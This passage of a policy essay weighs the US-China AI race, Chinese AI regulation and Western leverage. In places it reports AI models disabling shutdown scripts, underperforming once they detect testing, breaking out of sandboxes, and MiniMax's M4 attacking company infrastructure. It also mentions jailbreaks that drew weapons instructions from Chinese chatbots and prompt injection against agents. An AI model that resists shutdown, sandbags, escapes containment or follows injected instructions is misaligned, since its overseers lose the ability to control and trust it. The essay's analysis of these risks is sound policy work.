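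Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators inside the United States. In the test, this would lower the value of an aligned American system. But if that value fell from 1 to 0.8, the break-even point would rise only from 0.25 to 0.26, because the choice depends on how the American system compares with the Chinese one. The danger is more a reason for stronger legal limits on whoever controls American AI than a reason to slow down.

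#### War

A race might also lead to war before either side had finished, and Rendall and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. Military AI leaves commanders less time to decide in a crisis. A government can't measure its rival's AI the way it can count missiles, so both sides may think they would win. AI might also find the submarines and mobile missile launchers that a country relies on to strike back after a nuclear attack. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would keep these hidden even from a superintelligence, but a government that merely feared losing its deterrent could become quicker to fire in a crisis.

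Rendall and colleagues doubt that China would attack to stop an American AI project, because many leaders dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power attacking another over something that looks harmless. They think the danger would be greater if AI were visibly improving itself very fast. They also think a race would make a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, more likely to end in war. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI if it thought American companies were close to AGI. A big American lead is meant to give the United States room for safety work, but it could also make Beijing think it has little time left to act.

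International relations scholars call this a security dilemma. What one country does to defend itself looks like aggression to another, which arms itself in response. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* argues that Amodei ignores this problem and that his hostility towards China makes the danger he fears more likely.

To include war in the test, suppose racing adds a 5% chance of a war as bad as a misaligned AI, and delay adds none. The value of racing then falls from 0.65 to about 0.62, and delay is better as long as q is below 0.30, up from 0.25.

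But delay might increase the risk of war. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger comes from the long period before AGI arrives, when nobody is sure what it will do and governments may miscalculate. Faster development would shorten that period. Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that rapid development makes developers cut corners and could lead to accidents, misuse or violent conflict. Kreps's argument is more convincing if the uncertainty ends when AGI arrives. If one side then has a large advantage that the other can't measure, the most dangerous period may come after AGI arrives.

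#### Spending a lead on safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had a different answer to the risk of losing control. In 2024 he argued that the United States should race to build a healthy lead, and could then use part of that lead to get safety right. He thought it could also oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength.

Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes a lot. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first. The United States would then have to frighten China into accepting its rules, or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government with bearable losses. It would also have to want to use its lead to work on safety, and they think the Trump administration has shown little interest in that.

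Amodei's pacing plan also uses a lead to make time for safety work, but it starts now, while the United States is ahead. It partly avoids the first two objections because it doesn't depend on defeating China. The third objection still applies, because companies can't pace the whole industry without government support.

#### Is racing in a country's own interest?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go further and argue that racing is a mistake even for a selfish government. They rank the outcomes for a government twice, first as the usual case for racing would and then after counting the dangers. The numbers show only the order of the outcomes, and higher is better for the government making the choice.

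| Choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Race, in the usual view | 4 | 2 |
| Hold back, in the usual view | 3 | 0 |
| Race, after their corrections | 3 | 1 |
| Hold back, after their corrections | 3 | 0 |

The AI race is usually seen as a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower each side's payoff from 2 to 1 if both race, because of the catastrophic risks, and from 4 to 3 for a side that races alone, because the winner may not be able to dominate the loser.

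These corrections alone don't make holding back the better choice. Racing still works out as well as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. The case for restraint therefore depends on their further claim that racing provokes the rival to race. If the numbers measured real value, and China would certainly respond to an American race with its own, the United States would do better to hold back as long as China was less than two-thirds likely to race even if the United States held back. They take no position on what to do if the rival is certain to race regardless, because they think no country is certain to do so.

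RAND, an American research organization, reached a less hopeful conclusion using a mathematical model meant to be neutral. The model compares the benefits governments expect from being first with the risks they perceive, such as uncontrolled AI and war between great powers. The results suggest that incentives will keep favouring acceleration. The model describes what governments are likely to want given their beliefs, which may be wrong.

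### First at what?

"Getting there first" can mean more than one thing. Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he finds the warning about a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Like Alexander, he points out that one country may lead in models and another in putting AI to use. To turn a better model into drones, a country still has to find the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers and get the drones to the battlefield.

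He suggests asking what an advantage would let one side do to the other. A Chinese system that could disable American weapons through cyberattacks the United States could not detect or repair would be a serious threat, but a slightly higher benchmark score that lasted until the next American release would not be. He also asks whether the advantage works outside a benchmark, whether a country can deploy it widely and how long it would last.

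Bauschard also sees a contradiction in Amodei's essay. Amodei warns that AI may escape human control, but treats it as an obedient weapon when he discusses China. This criticism isn't quite fair, since Amodei first says that Chinese projects might lose control and then considers what would happen if they didn't. Bauschard's stronger objection is that Amodei leaves out the steps between a better model and military domination.

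Supporters of racing fill that gap with the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one country dominate the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that coming first would be enough. If AI improves in many small steps, a country at step 30 might dominate one at step 15 but not one at step 29. A large lead would also be hard to keep. They put AI companies' cybersecurity at level two or three on a five-level scale, where only level five would stop a determined attack by a leading state. A country falling far behind could steal the leader's model weights, sabotage its data centres or bomb them.

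AI that improves itself might open a large lead too quickly for any of this to work. But they think progress that fast would also make the winner more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no country would have the advantage. Their argument is a reason to think a decisive win is less likely, but it doesn't rule one out.

Anthropic dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line. It describes a continuing contest over who has the best models, who uses them most, whose systems the rest of the world adopts and who stays politically stable. On that view, a Chinese lead in models would be harmful, but the United States could recover. China getting ahead would then be less bad than if the winner's lead were permanent.

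If nobody wins for good, however, both countries will finish their systems, and either system could cause a catastrophe. The test then has to count the chance that both are aligned:

(1 − m)(1 − r) × (1 − q + qv)

With the original numbers, racing is worth 0.27 and delay is worth 0.29. Delay remains better until q reaches about 0.34. Both values are far lower than before because a misaligned Chinese system now does damage even when the United States is ahead. This assumes the two systems fail independently and that an aligned American system can't contain a misaligned Chinese one. If those assumptions are roughly right, the United States would gain much more from safer Chinese AI than from the delay in this example. Cutting r from 0.6 to 0.3 would raise the value of racing from 0.27 to 0.47.

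## Do Chinese regulators restrain AI capabilities now?

The argument that slowing down lets China win depends on China continuing at full speed. Chinese AI companies have more national rules to follow than American ones do, but those rules mostly don't slow them down. Chinese regulators control what AI systems tell the public, how companies offer them and, increasingly, how the technology leaves the country. As of early December 2026, Beijing had published no rule limiting how capable a model could be or how much compute a company could use to train one.

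### Who regulates AI in China

Of the Chinese agencies that oversee AI, data and online services, the Carnegie Endowment ranks the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) as the strongest. The CAC is also the office of a Communist Party commission that Xi Jinping chairs, so its priorities are the Party's. Two bodies under it do much of the technical work. TC260, a committee on cybersecurity standards, drafts many of China's AI standards, and CNCERT, the national computer emergency team, handles security incidents.

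The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a large state-backed institute that tests Chinese models for extreme risks, also helps to write the standards. Its head chairs TC260's working group on AI safety, according to *AI Safety in China #26* by Concordia AI, a Chinese research group that works on AI safety and reports on it in English.

Several other bodies have a say in AI policy. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) plans the economy. The industry ministry promotes AI companies, the science ministry funds research and oversees its ethics, and the security ministries and the armed forces have their own interests. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* compares this to Washington, where no single agency is clearly responsible for evaluating frontier models or deciding on their release.

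Official testing is still patchy. CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, runs safety tests, but companies choose whether to register for them (ChinAI, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*). A state-led project to build a safety benchmark for large models had only just begun in July, and it was meant for problems such as data leaks and made-up answers (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). In September Wang Zhiwei, who heads a division of the CAC's data and technology centre, admitted that China urgently needed routine professional testing to find contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to check the strength of safety guardrails (央广网, 2026, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*). With testing at this stage, regulators aren't ready to enforce a limit on capability, even if their leaders wanted one.

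### What each rule limits

| Instrument | Status | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, with registration before release | In force since August 2023 | Content, and release to the Chinese public |
| Ethics review of science and technology | In force since December 2023 | Some research projects, which need outside approval |
| Labelling of AI-generated content | In force since September 2025 | Content |
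| Revised Cybersecurity Law | In force since January 2026 | Nothing new for AI developers |
| Measures on humanlike AI services | In force since July 2026 | Deployment |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Guidance, September 2026 | Nothing by itself, though it advises on every stage |
| Standards and guides for AI agents | Drafts and proposals, 2026 | Deployment |
| Export controls on 23 AI technologies | Proposed in October 2026 | Transfer abroad |

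Registration is the strictest of these in practice. A company must carry out a security assessment and register with the CAC before it offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could sway opinion. The service must uphold "core socialist values". Under the technical standard accompanying the measures, companies test a model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable.

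The measures don't apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public. This exemption matters for the race because Amodei worries most about companies using a new model internally to research the next one. A company whose launch in China is delayed by a slow registration can still go ahead with its next training run.

Ethics review comes closer to limiting development itself. Institutions must have outside experts check certain projects before they begin, including highly autonomous decision systems for dangerous settings and algorithms that could mobilise public opinion. In principle, an expert panel could stop such a project. But this requirement covers particular uses, so a general-purpose model doesn't need approval merely for being more capable.

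The labelling rules require companies to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video. They have little to do with capability, though they take up much of the regulators' effort. Labelling was one of the main reasons enforcement intensified in 2026, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found no new binding duties in the revised Cybersecurity Law's clause on AI.

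The CAC's newest binding rules, issued in April 2026, cover services that imitate a human personality to maintain an emotional relationship with the user. They exempt customer service bots and workplace assistants. They also ban AI partners for minors (Concordia AI, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*).

China so far has only warnings and drafts on agents. OpenClaw, an agent program that can browse the web and work through databases without supervision, became very popular there early in 2026. CNCERT warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make it leak data. The Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" for users, and TC260 drafted a guide to installing, configuring and removing the program. TC260 has since proposed eight standards for agents in a 90-page report. The report is mostly about leaks, unauthorised use of tools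 and failures that spread between systems, but it also recommends limits on how autonomously agents may act and ways for people to interrupt them. Thirteen Chinese companies had earlier signed voluntary commitments on agent safety, according to Concordia AI.

China's proposed export controls restrict the transfer of AI technology abroad rather than its development at home. If the government thought the models too dangerous to build, it would probably restrict development too. On 16 October it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) described the controls as a way to limit transfers of tools that Beijing considers vital to national security. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, but a company would need clearance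 to license the underlying technology abroad or run it on foreign servers. Six days later, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration for open release and overseas licensing, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026).

China has no national law specifically on AI, Caixin reported on 4 November, but a broader law may be coming. The day before, an NDRC official told a press conference that work on one would speed up. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) relays accounts of planned safety standards that would cover AI systems from development to use, partly out of concern that AI could escape human control. If these standards become compulsory, they could apply to model training, which the present rules barely regulate. Officials have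 given no timetable.

### The push for growth

China has these rules, but it is also making a large effort to spread AI as fast as possible. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, launched its "AI Plus" programme to bring AI into industry, science, public services and daily life, with a target of 70% penetration of society and the economy within two years. In October 2025 the Party leadership, in its proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, called for fully implementing AI Plus and taking "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies. Local governments compete to help. Beijing's city government was handing out vouchers for computing time in 2026, Lawfare reported, and other cities offered AI developers subsidies.

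Most of AI Plus is about using AI rather than building the most powerful model, which fits Alexander's account that the Chinese government doesn't expect superintelligence. This may leave room for a limit on the largest training runs, which would hinder AI Plus much less than a limit on deployment, because factories and hospitals can do a lot with the models they already have. But the same chips are used for both training and deployment, and nobody in the government has publicly suggested separating the two.

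Growth and safety conflict most directly over open-weight models, because nobody can recall a downloaded model or repair its safeguards. Beijing still has good reasons to want developers to keep releasing them. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* lists goodwill abroad, customers for Chinese cloud services, attention for start-ups that need investors, and a way to undercut American companies' high prices. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* predicts at most a graded system, with tighter rules for riskier models. That system too would limit release, while leaving developers free to train the models and use them internally.

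On a Sinica Podcast episode about Kimi K3, one speaker described the Chinese government as balancing how competitive Chinese models are, what they mean for cybersecurity, and whether people can control them. Slower progress would help with control and possibly cybersecurity, but it would directly reduce competitiveness.

### What Chinese developers do about safety

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of 18 large language models, including American ones, in seven areas of extreme risk: hacking, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. It sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones, and no model reached red. But the researchers could not rule out that most of the models were already in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. *America and China Can Make AI Safer*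 (2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs, points to the warning signs of strategic deception in several models and says the findings mirror those of American developers.

The tests show that a Chinese state laboratory is looking for the same dangers as Western researchers, with similar methods, but not whether anyone acts on the results. The laboratory studied models that companies had already released, and it had no power to block a release.

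Companies have been slower to publish tests of their own. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a Concordia count in which only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported safety results alongside any release over the past year. Developers were counted if they did so for even one release. The result still looks like progress on the three out of 13 that Anthropic cited for 2025, though the two counts cover different lists of companies and may use different standards.

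Concordia counted only Chinese developers, so there is no comparable American figure. The nearest comparison is Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which reviewers graded American, Chinese and European companies on one scale. Anthropic came first, and OpenAI led on risk assessment. DeepSeek, Elon Musk's xAI and the French company Mistral failed, with Mistral last. The best American companies are therefore well ahead of DeepSeek, but xAI's grade shows that not all American companies follow good practice. California's SB 53 also requires some of the American companies' openness.

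What a company publishes is only a rough guide to how its models behave. In late 2025, Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, tested two leading Chinese chatbots, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. A three-year-old trick got them to give instructions for making drugs, explosives and anthrax in about five minutes. When the group tried one of the same prompts on ChatGPT, OpenAI closed the group's accounts. Colville asked why a country so fixed on regulating AI should lag on such a basic problem. The reason may be that the registration tests mostly cover political and social content, and companies put their effort into the tests they have to pass.

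Like the CAISI tests of DeepSeek, this is evidence about misuse, not alignment. Concordia AI monitors the two separately. In May 2026 it found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating, according to the post list of its *AI Safety in China*. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold.

Chinese AI companies did change their behaviour in the second half of 2026. Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, Moonshot curbed the hacking abilities of its Kimi models, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, set up a safety department. The state-owned Global Times reported that around the beginning of December DeepSeek published a policy for assessing systemic risks, with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models (Ma, 2026, *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures,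 including delaying release of parameters*).

In the most telling case, MiniMax found while training and testing its M4 model that the model could break out of a sandbox (a sealed test environment) and attack the company's infrastructure. MiniMax strengthened its defences, left some abilities out of the public version and offered them separately to a few approved research institutions in China. This was responsible and probably lost the company some customers, but it limited who could use the full abilities of a model MiniMax had already built.

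### How seriously does Beijing take loss of control?

The best evidence that Chinese regulators restrain AI capabilities is the AI safety framework that TC260 publishes each year under the CAC's guidance. The second version, in 2025, made preventing loss of control a governing principle, as *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) noted. The third, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), came out on 14 September and goes much further.

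In the framework's preface, TC260 warns that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating pace, and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction will exceed their ability to foresee and control it. The same concern led Amodei to call for a slowdown about two days earlier. The framework also describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, deliberately did badly on tests once they detected that they were being tested, and broke out of isolation to intrude on real systems. It commits China to studying shared international norms for catastrophic risk.

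But the governing principles don't cap AI capabilities. TC260 calls the promotion of AI innovation the "first priority" and wants research to be treated tolerantly, with supervised "sandboxes" where companies can experiment and make mistakes. It counts foreign export controls among the safety risks because they could cut off China's supply of chips. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and much of what Beijing calls AI safety is about protecting the state.

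The framework isn't law either. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, described it as a ruler that regulators can measure companies against, which gives companies a reason to follow it (华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026)). It may also be a preview of binding rules, since the CAC has been cautious about introducing new ones and uses these yearly updates to maintain its influence, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

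Chinese experts don't agree on how urgent the danger is. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote on the CAC's website that the aim of governance had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. China Daily reported that he called this a "major leap". Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University reports in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) that Chinese and American specialists have similar worries about where AI is heading. Monthly output of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. But CAICT ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority in its November 2025 safety report because it thought the event unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

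CAICT's ranking predates the OpenAI break-out and Framework 3.0, so it may be out of date. It is still a useful check on the more dramatic language because CAICT advises the ministry that would have to carry out many of the rules.

In the same Tsinghua collection, Lu Chuanying argues that the state can't only support or regulate companies developing AGI, because the investment is so large and the consequences so uncertain. A more active state might restrain AGI development, but it could just as easily back a single national project.

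Colville thinks Beijing uses the language of safety for other ends. An official commentary that accompanied an earlier version of the framework said the framework would "gain international trust in safety and compliance" and help Chinese AI expand abroad. In 2018 Xi called AI a "strategic lever" in global competition. Colville accepts that many Chinese scientists are sincere but doubts they could push against the government's priorities. China Media Project's earlier article *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) similarly argued that companies have little freedom to depart from the Party's goals for AI.

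Concern about AI safety can be both sincere and self-interested, though, in a ruling party that wants foreign customers and fears losing control of anything. Colville's evidence is stronger on what officials do than on why they do it. It shows that as of late 2025 they tolerated basic failures in products that they watched closely for political content. The changes at DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax since then are a reason to soften that conclusion slightly, but it is too early to know whether the companies will keep to them when a competitor releases something better.

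### What past crackdowns show

People who think China could quickly stop AI development if it wanted to usually point to its treatment of other technology companies. In November 2020 regulators halted the share sale of the payments company Ant Group, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to start. In July 2021 the government barred companies that tutored schoolchildren in core subjects from making a profit, and most of a huge industry collapsed within months. Founders and foreign investors could do little about either decision.

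AI companies obey too. By the time the rules on humanlike services took effect on 15 July 2026, Tencent had removed its feature for customised agents, and ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen were shutting theirs down, although users protested at losing their chat histories (China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026)). Three of the country's largest companies gave up a popular product about three months after the CAC issued the rules, which American regulators probably could not have achieved.

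But anyone can check whether a chatbot feature is still there, whereas a training run happens inside a data centre and the company running it can describe it however it likes. The closest precedent for a ban on training is Beijing's 2021 ban on bitcoin mining, which also fills warehouses with chips. China's share of the world's mining power fell from nearly half to almost nothing that summer, but by January 2022 it had recovered to about a fifth, according to estimates by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, because miners were operating in secret. Frontier training needs much larger sites than a hidden mine, so a ban on it ought to be easier to enforce, at least against the biggest companies.

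Local officials are another weak point. Provinces ignored environmental rules for decades while Beijing rewarded them for growth, and Colville thinks they could treat AI rules the same way. He gives the example of Hello Auto, a self-driving car company that planned 70,000 vehicles by 2027. Within months of the company's founding, one of its test cars ran over two pedestrians in Hunan, although China already had safety standards for such cars. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses Chinese cases from technology, finance and energy to argue that enforcement can fail in ways that treaty designers overlook. China's regulators also lack the political independence that proposals for limiting superintelligence often assume, so any restraint would last only as long as the leadership wanted it.

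China's leadership can change its mind, as it did about technology companies. In February 2025, Xi held a televised meeting with leading entrepreneurs, including Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Jack Ma. Ma, who founded Alibaba and Ant, had almost disappeared from public life after the crackdown.

Beijing's crackdowns on tutoring and online payments are good evidence that the Party could stop its AI developers, but almost no evidence that it would. Beijing considered those industries harmful or at least dispensable, and they gave China no edge over the United States, whereas AI is at the centre of its economic plans.

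Gene editing, one of Grace's examples, is a slightly more hopeful precedent because the government restrained research itself. Officials at first praised the gene-edited twins that He Jiankui announced in 2018. After scientists around the world condemned the experiment, officials punished him, outlawed unauthorised editing of embryos and required central approval for research on human gene editing. But China gave up little by adopting these rules, and it acted only after a scandal larger than any a Chinese AI system has yet caused.

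## Would Western pressure make Beijing slow its developers?

Beijing could probably stop its AI companies, and foreign governments might try to get it to do so. They could threaten China with losses until it agreed, convince its leaders that the danger is real, or slow down first and invite China to follow. So far, none of these has produced a Chinese limit on AI capabilities. But as far as public statements show, Washington has never asked for such a limit in exchange for one of its own.

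### Coercion, persuasion and example

The United States and its allies could withhold more of the chips and chipmaking tools that China still has to buy, or restrict other trade, until Beijing agreed to slow its developers. If the allies acted together, China couldn't simply buy the same tools elsewhere. But China might retaliate. It might also decide to make its own chips whatever the expense, which would leave the allies with less to withhold next time.

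Coercion can also spoil talks about safety. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) warn against using safety talks to press China to restrict its open-weight models. Almost all Chinese models are open, so Beijing would see the request as a backdoor attempt to hold back its industry. China's foreign ministry already suspects American coalitions of that aim. When the United States signed an agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, spokesperson Mao Ning objected to closed, exclusive "small circles" and called AI the common wealth of humanity, China News Service reported on 16 November.

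Persuasion works only if Chinese leaders come to see pacing as good for themselves. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal Washington think tank, argues that they might. The Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and a rogue AI that caused nationwide chaos could threaten its rule. The report quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs a research centre at Georgetown University. She thinks Americans could influence China a great deal by honestly showing what they are observing and what they are doing about it. The think tank wanted American officials to open the September talks with a technical briefing on the OpenAI break-out, then ask outright whether China was open to pacing.

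According to the same report, the Party probably fears American labs more than its own, which it believes it has under control. If so, evidence of an American accident would give Beijing a reason to want America to slow down, but no reason to slow its own labs. American warnings could even speed China up. If Alexander is right that China's leaders don't expect superintelligence, warning them that it is coming and is dangerous because it is so powerful may convince them only that it is powerful.

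Western governments' warnings would be more believable if they slowed their own developers first, because it would be hard to accuse them of bluffing after they had given up part of their lead. But China might take advantage of the delay without slowing down itself, which would matter more the longer the delay lasted.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment has proposed a related approach he calls "parallel" action, in which each country takes precautions for its own reasons and tells the other about them, without making them conditional on anything in return. MacCarthy and Schonander offer a precedent from 2024, when President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither leader's policy depended on the other's. But neither leader gave up anything he wanted, whereas a country that slows its AI development gives up capabilities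 it wants.

There is a little evidence that Chinese developers follow American examples. Moonshot, Z.AI and MiniMax began to hold back dangerous abilities or stage their releases a few months after Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos. They may have copied the practice, though MiniMax also had alarming test results of its own. These companies limited who could use a model but kept training new ones.

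### How Beijing answered Amodei

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei argued for a slowdown that would eventually include China. He also urged Washington to take coercive measures: refusing to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and cracking down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad.

The reply came within two days. As Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that Washington wanted "technological hegemony" in AI. The ministry was responding to a chief executive's personal essay almost as if it were American policy. The state-owned Global Times then gathered three Chinese researchers to criticize it:

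- Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms and technology, called the proposal inappropriate, groundless and hostile. He said Amodei admits that pacing will need China's cooperation, yet wants to restrict its chips, computing power and models and openly seeks a wider American lead.
- Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.
- Liu Shaoshan, who directs robotics research at an institute in Shenzhen, said that once people describe AI as the technology that decides national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" and stops being an ordinary business.

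These critics rejected Amodei's terms. In the remarks Stan quotes, none of them denies that AI could escape human control, and none says whether China would accept a limit that applied equally to both countries. Chinese officials can evidently share Amodei's worry and still regard his remedy as an attack. TC260 warned in its framework, published the same day as the Global Times report, that AI was improving itself at an accelerating pace.

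Liu's comment also shows how persuasion can backfire. Amodei described AI as decisive in order to explain why everyone should be careful, but a Chinese reader could just as easily conclude that China must have its own Anthropic and protect it.

#### Conditions from state television

A post that the state broadcaster CCTV published around the start of September is more informative about what Beijing might accept. Many observers read it as a statement of China's conditions for the September talks. According to the Center for American Progress, the post said that negotiators should separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and that the United States should prove that any rules bind its own companies just as effectively. It suggested that Washington begin by investigating companies like Anthropic and subjecting them to outside audits.

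The think tank thought the United States had already met much of the second condition. In June the government placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which took them off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. Chinese open-weight models face fewer restrictions in the United States than American models do. But the American restrictions cover release, so they don't show that Washington is willing to limit what its companies train.

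Negotiators could easily get stuck on the first condition, because Beijing would presumably count chip controls as competition, while Washington defends them as security. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has noted that the Chinese also define "loss of control" in many different ways, which makes it easy for either side to avoid agreeing. But the think tank also mentions a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could do serious harm. Though vague, it is the closest either side has publicly come to proposing a shared limit on capabilities.

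### Offering to lift restrictions in return for pacing

Amodei wants any slowdown to preserve the American lead, at least in the near term. In October Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argued in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, an article for Lawfare, that China will not agree to a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten China with "throttling" to get a deal that binds both countries. Their subtitle, "Trade Throttling for Pacing", suggests that Washington would give up the throttling if Beijing agreed to pace. The most obvious target is China's supply of compute, but a threat could also cover other trade.

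To see what the threat would have to achieve, suppose winning the race is worth 10 to Beijing and losing is worth nothing.

| China's options | Value to China |
|---|---|
| Race with its present access to chips, with a 30% chance of winning | 3 |
| Race while throttled, with a 15% chance of winning | 1.5 |
| Sign a pact on equal terms | 2.5 |
| Sign a pact that keeps China behind | 1 |

Without the threat of throttling, China races, because its payoff from racing is 3, compared with 2.5 from the equal pact. If it believes the threat, it prefers the equal pact to racing while throttled, but still refuses the pact that keeps it behind. Goldstein and Salib predict this result, but it depends on how severely the United States can throttle China. If throttling cut China's chance of winning below 10%, Beijing would do better to accept even the pact that keeps it behind.

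The threat fails if Chinese leaders think they would still have at least a 25% chance, perhaps because they expect to make enough chips themselves. It also fails if they doubt that signing would bring relief. If the throttling continued, an equal pact would in practice keep China behind, so it would be worth only 1. For the threat to work, Beijing would then have to believe there was at least a one-in-three chance that Washington would keep its word.

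#### What export controls have achieved

Washington has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, and Beijing has not announced any limit on AI capabilities since then. The controls were meant to keep China behind, and Washington never offered to lift them if Beijing slowed its developers, so they aren't a fair test of whether such pressure would work. They do show how effectively the United States can apply pressure and how China responds.

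Export controls are limiting China's access to compute, despite smuggling. A government trying to convince Beijing that it can slow Chinese developers could point to China's small share of the world's compute and to the delays Moonshot expects.

China has responded partly by trying to do without American chips. The day after the Shenzhen summit in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the best one China could buy under licence. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports him saying that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, and that he thought it was probably many years behind. If he is right, the threat could work for years. But Beijing's own view matters more for bargaining, and a country that turns down chips it could buy may be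 confident about its own. The low orders also suggest that permission to buy more H200s would be a poor reward, though access to Nvidia's best chips might be a better one.

China has its own leverage against a broader threat to trade. In 2025 it answered American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The restrictions cut supplies to the United States and other countries, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. More than a year later, the White House was still trying to restore shipments to what it considered appropriate levels.

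The trade truce also gives some idea of what pressure can achieve. In September the two governments extended it by only two months. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reported that China was meeting its commitment to buy 25 million tons of soybeans but was behind on a pledge to buy $17 billion of other farm goods. Bargaining therefore got China to do some of what it had promised. Buying soybeans is a small concession for China, and customs officers can check the amounts. Limiting AI capabilities would be a much larger concession and harder to check, so the soybean deal is only weak evidence that Beijing would keep a pacing deal.

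Washington has also done little to suggest that cooperation would bring relief. Its rule on remote access to chips, announced on 16 November, took effect on the 19th, the day Trump and Xi met. If new controls come regardless of what China does, Beijing has no reason to make concessions to avoid them. Several bills in Congress would tighten the controls further, and a president can't easily promise to lift restrictions that Congress has written into law. Washington has now adopted one of the chip measures in Amodei's September essay but no speed limit, which makes the Chinese critics' reading of the essay look more reasonable.

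#### Should chips be part of the bargain?

MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls out of the talks, and they reject deals such as giving China better chips in return for restricting its open models. They want technical experts to exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, with no binding promises. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants tighter controls, agrees that the talks should cover only safety. But he hopes the talks will achieve more, including some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities.

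Talks are easier to start and less likely to break down if they exclude chips, but the Americans then have little to offer. Exchanging testing methods might persuade Chinese officials that they have a problem, but it gives them no other reason to accept a burdensome limit. If the aim is a slowdown rather than better testing, the two governments will probably have to bargain at some point.

In Gan's model, however, a large gap in chips makes a joint pause easier to keep, so selling China large numbers of chips in exchange for a pause would make the pause less stable. The American government could instead offer lower tariffs, or supply chips only to data centres that inspectors could monitor. Neither offer would satisfy a Chinese government that insists on catching up, but a deal that let China catch up would probably lose support in Washington.

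### What the two governments have agreed

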